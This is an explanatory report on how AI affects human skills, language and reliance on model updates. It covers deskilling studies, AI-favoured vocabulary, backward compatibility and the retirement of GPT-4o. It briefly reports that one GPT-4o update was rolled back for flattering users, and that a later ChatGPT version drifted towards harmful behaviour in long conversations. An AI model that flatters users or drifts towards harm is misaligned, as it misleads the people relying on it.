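Other experiments have found that AI can help people learn. In Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar topic with AI scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on tests they took without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The AI let them spend less time writing a required essay on the topic and more time looking for information. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill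 Formation*, the gains went mainly to students who asked for explanations. Students who had the AI generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the AI. The same survey describes trials with 1,222 participants in which using AI harmed people's later performance without it, mainly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

These results are consistent with each other if the effect on skills depends on which part of the work the AI takes over. A student who wants to understand a topic may lose little by getting help with the essay, but someone learning to write essays would lose the practice they need. Good design may also improve learning as well as prevent harm. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found some gains on a delayed maths test when the AI was part of exercises that required several correct answers in a row, though these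 gains were only marginally significant.

### Skills that fade

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

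*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

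Chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop of this size, but something other than AI might. The review mentions the season, longer-term trends and changes in the mix of patients. The mix matters because some patients have more adenomas to find. People aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower after the centres introduced AI. However, this adjustment can't account for differences that the researchers didn't record or include.

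The reason for the examination can matter just as much. In a later Norwegian trial, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56 per cent of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16 per cent of those with inflammatory bowel disease. At those rates, if 15 of every 100 patients came for bowel disease instead of surveillance, the overall rate would fall by six percentage points without any change in the doctors' skill. A shift that large in a few months would be surprising, but a smaller one could account for part of a drop. A comparison with similar centres that did not introduce AI would have shown whether detection was falling anyway. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop.

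Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost an ability. They were still using AI for other patients and might have become used to waiting for it to mark a growth. The Norwegian trial instead tested doctors after taking the AI away (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The less experienced doctors had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial.

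| Patients in whom doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's polyp detection differed significantly before and after AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 per cent lower afterwards, with a confidence interval from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely for these doctors. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

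However, the experienced Norwegian doctors didn't find more polyps with AI either, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Ordinary learning could have hidden a loss among the less experienced doctors, since the examinations after they used AI took place an average of 17 months later than those before. Two of them also did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. The trials also used different measures. The Norwegian doctors judged a polyp's size by eye, while identifying an adenoma requires a laboratory.

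Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after a hospital introduced AI. Doctors who had found many adenomas at the start improved faster, while those who had found few showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the results reassuring, but doctors gain experience over three years with or without AI. The Polish study is therefore an early warning about how doctors perform while they regularly use AI, but it is not good evidence that they permanently lose their skill.

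### Skills that improve

Professional players of the board game Go seem to have improved after AI programs began to beat them. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, who said afterwards that it made him question whether the moves he knew were right. Other programs that could beat any human followed, and players could study with them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game.

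They scored each move with KataGo, another program that plays better than any human. KataGo estimated the chance of winning after the player's move and after its own preferred move, and the score was

quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move).

The average quality of Go players' moves changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Each move's score was 100 minus the gap, in percentage points, between the chance of winning after the move chosen by KataGo, a Go program, and the chance after the player's move. If KataGo's move gave a 54 per cent chance and the player's gave 51 per cent, the score would be 97. Players also left familiar sequences earlier, as measured by the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the records.

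These new moves improved more than other moves after the programs appeared, by an average of 1.11 points compared with 0.60. New moves had scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on average, and the gap shrank to 0.09. Trying something new was therefore much less of a disadvantage, but it was still not better on average than playing a known sequence.

Go players probably learned something general about which moves are good, since memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of their improvement. Quality rose even among the 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred moves. It also rose among moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position nobody has played before.

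Like the Polish study, this is a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty itself caused the improvement. But a gradual trend is a poor explanation, because the change came after a long flat period and began when the programs arrived.

Less experienced doctors in Norway also did better with AI, but their gain did not clearly last. One possible reason is that a colonoscopy system may mark a growth before the doctor has found it, whereas a Go player can choose a move before seeing the program's choice. However, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who trained without it, though the study included only six doctors.

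### When losing a skill matters

People have given up many skills without much harm. Bastani and colleagues mention handwriting, which matters less to people who type, and arithmetic, which matters less to people with calculators. Losing a skill matters more if the tool can fail or become unavailable, or if a person still has to supervise it.

Suppose doctors find adenomas in 6 more of every 100 patients when they use AI, but in 6 fewer of every 100 when they don't, because they have come to depend on it. If a hospital uses AI for 80 of every 100 patients, it finds adenomas in 4.8 more patients with AI and 1.2 fewer without, a net gain of 3.6. If it has enough machines for only 30, it gains 1.8 and loses 4.2, so it would have done better if it had never adopted AI. Even in the hospital that gains overall, the 20 patients examined without AI are worse off.

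A rare failure can matter more than average performance if it is dangerous enough. Bastani and colleagues cite a 2013 safety alert from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot so that they could still fly safely when it failed.

People need skill to supervise an AI tool, even if it is always available. A pupil who can't solve a problem will struggle to notice that GPT Base has solved it wrongly. Programmers who review AI-written code need to find its faults, and in Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the gap between people with AI and the others was widest on this skill. Programmers have less need to remember exactly how to write each command. Shen and Tamkin left that out of the quiz because an AI or a web search can easily correct such errors.

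People can't always tell that they are losing a skill, as the pupils in Bastani and colleagues' study showed, so someone has to test them without the tool. The Polish researchers could measure a drop only because the centres still did some colonoscopies without AI. A hospital that used AI for every patient would have no such record, and might not learn that its doctors had got worse until the system broke down.

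## Do people change how they speak and write because of machines?

People may not notice when a machine changes their language, just as they may not notice when they lose a skill to one. Their language can change through linguistic accommodation or through exposure. In accommodation, people move their words, grammar or pronunciation closer to a partner's, or adjust them to suit what they think the partner can understand. A man who says "timer, ten minutes" to a smart speaker but would ask his wife in a full sentence is accommodating, as is someone who rewords a prompt until a model gets it right. In exposure, someone who reads a lot of AI-written text may start to use words that AI models use unusually often. Accommodation should stop when people are no longer addressing the machine, but a habit picked up through exposure can carry over to any conversation, even with people who have never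 used a chatbot.

### Choosing words for a computer

To test accommodation, psychologists had participants type the names of pictures for an unseen partner and pick out pictures that the partner named (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, *Linguistic alignment between people and computers*, 2010). Some participants thought the partner was a person, and others thought it was a computer. Every partner was actually a program that gave scripted answers, so any difference between the groups had to come from what they believed.

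The researchers chose objects with one common name and one unusual but acceptable name, such as "bench" and "seat". One experiment worked like this:

1. The participant calls the object a "bench" twice, and each time the screen shows that the partner chose the right picture.
2. The partner calls the same object a "seat".
3. The participant has to name it again.

Participants switched to their partner's word 67 per cent of the time when they thought the partner was a computer, compared with 15 per cent when they thought it was a person.

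In another experiment, by Pearson and colleagues, all the participants thought their partner was a computer, but they saw different startup screens. One screen advertised a "basic version", with a 1987 copyright date and a magazine review that praised its low price. The other advertised an expensive professional edition with the current year's date. The program then behaved identically in both cases and made no mistakes, but participants reused its words more often if they had seen the basic screen.

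People might reuse a partner's word because seeing or hearing it made it easier to retrieve, an effect psychologists call priming. They might also reuse it to be polite or to help the partner understand them. Priming should work equally well with any partner, and there is no obvious reason to be more polite to a computer than to a person. Branigan and colleagues therefore concluded that the extra reuse with computers came mainly from people wanting to be understood.

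But the participants had already seen the program understand "bench" twice. In a similar experiment with supposedly human partners, people reused a non-native speaker's words more than a native speaker's, but this difference disappeared when they could see that the partner understood them. People seem slower to change their minds about what a computer can understand than about what a person can.

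The evidence from spoken conversation is mixed. Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2011), in *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*, found that people reused their partner's words more with computers in both typed and spoken games. But *Let's Talk about Dialogue* describes spoken tasks in which people matched the words and grammar of human and computer partners equally. A robotic voice made no difference either, although people had rated it as less competent than a more human one. Priming alone could explain those results. All these experiments predate today's chatbots. If people now expect a computer to understand almost any word, they may have less reason to borrow its vocabulary.

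### Who has to adjust their speech

People also change their speed, volume and pronunciation when they talk to machines. In 1998 research by Oviatt and colleagues, cited by Branigan and colleagues, people spoke to computers more slowly and loudly and with exaggerated pronunciation, much as they might to someone still learning the language. In a study by Bell and colleagues, participants talked to an animated character that an experimenter secretly controlled. They sped up when the character spoke quickly, but less so when it seemed to have trouble understanding them.

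Stoyanchev and Stent (2009), in *Concept Form Adaptation in Human-Computer Dialog*, found that users of the spoken dialogue system Let's Go! adopted its way of stating times. Designers can therefore have a system use phrases that it recognises well, to lead users towards them, and tune it to expect those phrases.

How much people have to adjust depends on how well the software recognises their normal speech. Researchers usually measure this with the word error rate:

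word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken.

Suppose someone says "call my sister Denise after work" and the software transcribes it as "call my sister the niece after work". It got one word wrong and added another, making two errors in the six words spoken, an error rate of 33 per cent.

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found error rates up to twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers, according to *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021). Those systems are now at least six years old, so the figures may be out of date. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of research on medical records, also reports disproportionately high error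 rates for Black speakers. That finding concerns details such as filler words, so it doesn't show whether the overall gap has narrowed.

Mengesha and colleagues asked 30 Black Americans to record their experiences with voice technology over two weeks. Twenty-eight said they had changed how they spoke so the software would understand them. One said he spoke very clearly and left out his usual slang. Having to do this bothered 20 participants, frustrated 16 and made 5 self-conscious. Most blamed the technology for its errors, but 5 blamed the way they spoke.

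The figure of 28 out of 30 can't be generalized to all Black users, because the researchers chose only people who already thought that errors happened because of how they spoke. The study also had no white participants for comparison. But it does record effort that an error rate can miss. If a user drops her normal accent and the software then gets every word right, the error rate is zero despite her effort. These users adjusted because the software often didn't understand them, whereas players in the picture game adjusted to a program that already did.

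### Counting the words that AI favours

The effect of exposure to AI writing is harder to study, because a text doesn't show whether a person or an AI chose its words. Some words, such as "delve", became much more common in scientific papers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) measured the rise in 15.1 million abstracts. For each word, the study extended the linear trend in the share of abstracts containing it from 2021 and 2022 to 2024, then compared this prediction with the actual share. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted, while the share containing the rarer word "delves" was 28 times the predicted share.

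Earlier jumps in vocabulary mostly came from new subjects, such as the coronavirus. Kobak and colleagues found 379 style words that had become unusually common in 2024. Between 2013 and 2019, no word had exceeded its expected share of abstracts by more than one percentage point. Ordinary language change is therefore unlikely to explain why so many words rose at once, though it could account for part of the rise in any one of them. The researchers estimated that AI had helped with at least 13.5 per cent of abstracts in 2024, based on how many contained at least one of a set of these words.

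This is a minimum because an AI-edited abstract may contain none of the words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, developed a way to get closer to the true figure. If *β* is the share of papers written with AI's help, the share of all papers that contain a particular word is

*q* = (1 − *β*)*h* + *βa*,

where *h* is the share among papers written without AI and *a* is the share among papers written with it. Solving for *β* gives

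*β* = (*q* − *h*) / (*a* − *h*).

Nobody can observe *a* directly, but it can't be more than 1, so *β* must be at least (*q* − *h*) / (1 − *h*). In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50 per cent of abstracts (*q*), while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33 per cent (*h*). This implies that AI helped with at least 0.17/0.67, or 25 per cent, of abstracts.

The researchers then used a set of words so large that nearly every AI-assisted paper should contain at least one of them, which brings the minimum estimate close to the true share. They estimated that 89 per cent of full biomedical papers in December 2025 were AI-assisted, including those in which AI edited only a paragraph. For 255-word passages, the estimate was 68 per cent in discussion sections and 32 per cent in descriptions of methods.

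All these estimates rely on a guess about how people would write now without AI's help. If researchers had begun to copy AI's style, so that 40 per cent of the abstracts they wrote by themselves now contained "these", the minimum would be 0.10/0.60, or 17 per cent, instead of 25. An ordinary change in fashion would have the same effect. If researchers were avoiding the word because it looked like AI writing, the minimum would be higher than 25 per cent. The word count would be the same in every case, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

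The guess also becomes less reliable the further it is from 2022. Holzwarth and colleagues think people's own vocabulary has changed less, and more slowly, than AI editing has changed their texts. Their estimates broadly agree with surveys, including one from 2025 in which over 70 per cent of respondents said they used AI to help write.

### Whether people start to talk like AI

AI can't edit a sentence while someone is saying it, so AI editing can't explain changes in spontaneous speech. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, and the updated version of the paper covers episodes up to April 2026. They used software to pick out 824,634 episodes that sounded unscripted. For each word they studied, they made a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT doesn't favour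 but whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. If use of "delve" rises after the release and use of the mix doesn't, ordinary trends are a less likely explanation.

In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was 44 per cent above the control between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95 per cent confidence interval 22 to 63 per cent). It rose by about 30 per cent in podcasts on education and business, but not in those on sport. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their controls, 13 of them clearly. When the researchers repeated the analysis with false release dates from before ChatGPT existed, they found no such rise.

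The rise in "delve" reversed from mid-2024, and its use ended up 15 per cent below the control in science and technology podcasts. By then the word had become known as a sign of AI writing, so speakers may have avoided it. Newer models also used it less, so people may have come across it less often. Other words, such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common.

Podcast speakers could have picked up these words from a chatbot, AI-edited articles or other people, and the recordings can't show which. Yakura and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud for a future human player. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative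 23 per cent. Only 15 people noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

The chatbot had gone by then, so these participants weren't choosing words to help a machine understand them. But they were still describing pictures in the same experiment, and may have assumed that a word that worked earlier would work for the next player. Their preference was weaker when they only had to choose between two names for an object. They chose the chatbot's word 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The experiment lasted a single session, so it can't show whether people keep using such a word for weeks.

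### Writing that becomes more alike

AI can make people's writing more alike even if it doesn't change their own vocabulary. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 60 people in India and 58 in the US write in English about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and draft an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote without help, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept them by pressing a key. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

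The researchers used a language model to score how similar the texts were in meaning. On a scale where 1 is the most similar, Indian and American texts on the same topic averaged 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them. To find out which group's writing had changed, they compared texts one group wrote with AI to texts the other wrote without it. AI brought Indian writing closer to unassisted American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to unassisted Indian writing by 0.12, both of which are small effects.

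The change went beyond foods and festivals. A program that guessed the writer's country was right for 83 per cent of emails written without AI and 60 per cent of those written with it. Guessing "India" for every email written with AI would have been right 55 per cent of the time. Grammar correction doesn't seem to be the main reason, because the suggestions did not significantly reduce errors in the Indian texts.

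Some details also disappeared from essays written with AI suggestions. One person who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their family, while another who had AI suggestions wrote about "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". There is less evidence that AI changed which topics people chose. Sushi appeared in three Indian essays written with AI and none written without it, but the share about Christmas hardly differed, at 13.9 per cent with AI and 12.5 per cent without.

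On average, AI suggestions supplied 53 per cent of the characters in the Indian participants' texts and 42 per cent in the Americans'. The texts may therefore have become more alike largely because GPT-4o wrote so much of them. Agarwal and colleagues did not ask participants to write again without suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether the writers themselves had changed.

Biomedical papers show a similar convergence on a much larger scale. Before ChatGPT, the words that AI uses especially often were much rarer in papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers. By 2025 that difference had almost disappeared. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that AI helped with 72 per cent of papers from these countries in 2025, against 37 per cent from mainly English-speaking ones. Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may be better at noticing and removing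 these words, so the real gap in AI use could be smaller. If AI made the changes after researchers finished their drafts, the English of those writing in a second language may be the same as before.

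## What happens when an update changes a system people had learned to use?

Newer models use "delve" less than older ones did, and people who had picked up the word from a chatbot could ignore the change. An update matters more to someone who has learned which of a system's answers to trust. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, who also built the Marvin game, examines this problem. A shorter version is titled *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*.

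In one hypothetical example, a doctor uses an AI system to predict which patients will soon return to hospital, so that she can enrol them in a costly support programme. The system is right 95 per cent of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98 per cent of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. She gets no warning of the new errors, so she may make the wrong decision for patients she would have handled correctly before.

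### How a more accurate model can make a team worse

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to what users have learned. Their compatibility score is

*C* = cases that both models get right / cases that the old model got right.

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors.

Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 90. The new model corrects 18 of the old model's 20 errors but gets 8 of the old 80 wrong. It therefore keeps 72 of the 80 correct answers, for a score of 0.9. Users had stopped checking the 80 cases the old model got right, so they accept all 8 new errors. They also keep checking the 18 cases the new model corrected, so they gain nothing from the improvement.

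In the Marvin game, users earn 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lose 16 for accepting a wrong one, which shows how much an update can cost them. The table assumes the user knew exactly where the old model failed.

| | No update | Update with a score of 0.9 | Update with a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the model gets right | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Earnings if the user keeps her old rule | 320 cents | 72 × 4 − 8 × 16 = 160 cents | 320 cents |
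| Earnings once she knows the new errors | 320 cents | 360 cents | 360 cents |

The incompatible update halves her earnings until she learns the new pattern. After that, she earns only 40 cents more per 100 cases than she did with the old model. For every 100 cases she handles with the old rule after the update, she needs 400 with the new one to make up the loss.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with real players. Each judged 150 objects, and halfway through, some got an update that raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent. For one group, the update was compatible. If Marvin had failed on blue squares, for instance, it might now fail only on small blue squares. For another group, Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. Players with the compatible update did better than players with no update, while those with the incompatible update did worse because they had to relearn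 when to trust Marvin. Their performance dipped after the update and then settled again. The doctor would relearn much more slowly, because she might wait a month to learn whether a patient came back.

### Training a model to avoid new errors

Ordinary training does not take into account what an earlier version got right. Bansal and colleagues simulated updates by training one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000 to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital or loan defaults. The second model always performed better overall, but it correctly predicted only 40 to 76 per cent of the cases that the first had got right. Few developers would release a system trained on only 200 examples, so real updates may preserve more of the earlier version's correct answers.

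The researchers' remedy changes what the training algorithm tries to minimise. Normally this is a loss, *L*, which is larger when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. They add a penalty for new errors:

total loss = *L* + *λD*,

where *D* equals *L* if the old model got the case right and zero if it didn't. With *λ* = 1, an error on a case that the old model got right counts twice. The simulated updates could become somewhat more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but beyond a certain point each further gain in compatibility cost more accuracy. The researchers also tried penalising every difference from the old model, which has the drawback of teaching the new model to repeat the old one's mistakes.

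Using the same penalty for everyone ignores that users see different cases. A radiographer who scans only children isn't affected by new errors on adults. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) adjusted the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off by about 20 per cent on average and by up to 300 per cent for some users.

### Negative flips in language models

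Researchers who study language models call an answer a negative flip if it was right before an update and wrong after it. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) divide the number of negative flips by the total number of cases, which gives 8 per cent in the earlier example. Other researchers divide by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 10 per cent. This second rate equals one minus the compatibility score. Both groups call their result the negative flip rate, so figures from different papers aren't always comparable.

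Echterhoff and colleagues fine-tuned older and newer versions of small open models for the same tasks and compared their answers. On a multiple-choice test of language understanding, Llama 1 got 72.7 per cent right and Llama 2 got 72.9 per cent. Despite the similar scores, 10.3 per cent of all the answers had gone from right to wrong, and slightly more had gone from wrong to right. The update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 raised accuracy by 8 points on the same test, and only 3.1 per cent of answers went from right to wrong.

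To reduce the flips, the researchers trained a compatibility adapter, a small set of extra parameters that tunes the new model for one task. It works on one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

1. If the adapted model already predicts the right token, training pulls it towards the new model's predictions.
2. If it predicts the wrong token, training pulls it towards the old model's predictions.

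For the Llama update, the adapter cut negative flips from 10.3 to 6.1 per cent of cases, a reduction of about 40 per cent, and raised accuracy to 79.5 per cent. A model that makes fewer errors usually has fewer negative flips, but total errors fell by only 24 per cent, so that explains only part of the drop. The adapter helped much less when the new model was already far better than the old one. For the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, it slightly increased negative flips on this test.

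Echterhoff and colleagues also count cases where both versions are wrong but in different ways, since a user may have learned to cope with a familiar mistake. They did not test the adapter with users, so they don't know whether people would notice the difference. They also warn that the adapter could pass on the old model's biases.

Newer models still get some cases wrong that their predecessors got right, even when they are better overall. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) had models grade how well documents answered search queries. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better than version 3.1 overall, but it wrongly graded 5.7 per cent of the cases that 3.1 had got right. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with 3.5, this regression rate was 4.8 per cent with one prompt and 11.5 per cent with another that used a detailed marking scheme. A company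 could therefore make updates more disruptive by writing more elaborate instructions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for ways to predict which answers an update will break and found none that worked in general, so users still have to rerun their own cases.

### When the name stays the same

People who use a model over the internet may not know that it has changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while GPT-3.5 became much better at it. Both models made more formatting mistakes when they wrote code.

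A model's behaviour can change without any loss of ability. If half the numbers in a test are prime, a model that always answers "composite" will score 50 per cent. GPT-4 could have fallen to 51 per cent because its usual answer changed, without losing any skill at arithmetic. Correct code may also fail to run because the model put extra text around it. A different prompt might fix either problem. Chen and colleagues found evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, and they thought this was behind many of the changes. Company software that ran the code automatically stopped working whether or not the model had lost any ability.

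Some of the apparent change is also chance. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that the same version gave a different answer in 2.8 or 7.0 per cent of cases when they asked again. Researchers who compare versions by asking each question once would count some of those differences as effects of the update. The same paper describes a more recent case of drift, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a single model name that OpenAI can switch to a new version. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

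### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o as an option for paying subscribers. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in late September that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February.

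OpenAI said that just 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reported that only paying subscribers could select a model. If OpenAI counted everyone, most of the other 99.9 per cent could not have chosen GPT-4o. A daily figure also leaves out people who used it on other days. Even 0.1 per cent is 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

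In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 13 per cent described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks. These users had learned its quirks and built prompts and routines around it, and one called its sudden removal a huge blow to their creative business. About 27 per cent expressed emotional attachment. One user had a companion called Rui and said without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Others complained that OpenAI had taken away a choice they were paying for.

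Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28 per cent used the language of rights, compared with 15 per cent of other posts. Lai suggests that the loss of choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest. But complaining about a lost choice is already close to claiming a right to choose, so the two would tend to appear together anyway.

Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, up to the end of March 2026. The table shows the most common reasons in posts that gave any, and a post could have two.

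| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 37% |
| Its style and the quality of its responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared history | 11% |

Among posts that made a demand, 46 per cent called on OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, and 42 per cent asked for access to GPT-4o. A language model sorted the posts, and Wu has not finished checking the results against human judgements. Both studies cover only people who posted under the protest's hashtag, and Lai's posts came from just 381 accounts, so we can't use them to estimate how many users preferred GPT-5 or got used to it without trouble.

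A compatibility score counts only right and wrong answers, so it would miss much of what users said they had lost when they called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compared several generations of GPT models, disputes that the real difference was a loss of empathy. Users may have been reacting to something else, such as a change in phrasing they were used to. Their distress isn't necessarily a sign of illness. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, a viewpoint article on mental health, argues that distress may be an expected response when a source of support suddenly disappears, and treats it partly as a matter of consumer protection.

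### Making updates easier to live with

Advance notice gives people time to finish projects and test the replacement. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before removing GPT-4o for the final time, compared with three months for the GPT-5 models it removed from ChatGPT on the same day. GPT-4o's users may have had more warning than that suggests, since OpenAI had already removed it once.

*When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source applications coped when companies shut down the models they used. Of the updates developers made after a shutdown, 63 per cent of those replacing an Anthropic model came after something had broken, compared with 29 per cent for Google and 19 per cent for OpenAI. Breakage was more common when companies gave less notice, but three companies are too few to show that notice caused the difference. Notice also helps only if someone acts on it. In 14 of 180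 cases the application failed silently, and one program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

During an overlap period, both versions are available, so users can try the same requests on each. OpenAI lets organisations turn on some older models for a limited time, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months to adapt its prompts the first time it moved to a new model. Tursio then built a set of tests to run on each new model. Staff rewrite the prompts that fail and repeat the tests until everything passes. With this method, a move takes a couple of weeks.

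Developers who build on a model can often pin a version, which means requesting a dated copy that stays the same until the company retires it. But they can pin only the versions that the company releases as dated copies. GPT-4o's last dated version is from November 2024, although OpenAI kept updating the model in ChatGPT after that. Wu notes that OpenAI had planned to bring a March 2025 update to a dated version but still hadn't done so. In February 2026, OpenAI also withdrew the undated version that had given developers access to ChatGPT's GPT-4o.

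Change logs tell people that a system has changed, but may not tell them which of their prompts will now fail. For example, a February 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes an update to GPT-5.2 Instant as improving "response style and quality". Negative flip rates, which measure how often the new version fails where the old one succeeded, would be more useful if given for different kinds of task, though they wouldn't identify the individual cases.

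Style controls address the complaints about tone. OpenAI said that feedback about GPT-4o had shaped its later models, which let users choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. These settings may make a new model sound more like the old one, but they won't make it fail on the same tasks. OpenAI did not report how many of GPT-4o's remaining users found the later models close enough.

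These improvements were one of OpenAI's reasons for retiring GPT-4o. The others were that most people had moved to GPT-5.2 and that having fewer models would let the company concentrate on the ones most people use. People had moved partly because OpenAI changed the default, so this is weak evidence of what they preferred. The last reason is stronger, since each model a company keeps needs computing capacity and maintenance.

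There can also be good reasons not to preserve old behaviour. OpenAI had already rolled back one GPT-4o update for being too flattering, and it listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements. Lai recommends archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. Those measures would help people who mainly objected to how suddenly GPT-4o disappeared. But some users may have been attached to the behaviour OpenAI was trying to remove, and no replacement could keep that behaviour for them while also being safer in OpenAI's view.

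## Should a system adapt itself or let the user adjust it?

The warmth setting in OpenAI's newer models makes ChatGPT's tone adaptable. If the chatbot instead inferred from each person's messages how warm they wanted it to be, its tone would be adaptive.

An adaptive system changes on its own, which saves people effort and can help those who would never open a settings page. But it may guess wrong, and people can find its changes harder to predict. An adaptable system changes only when the user tells it to, but the user has to know that the setting exists, work out what to choose, and remember to change it when their needs change.

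### Menus that rearrange themselves

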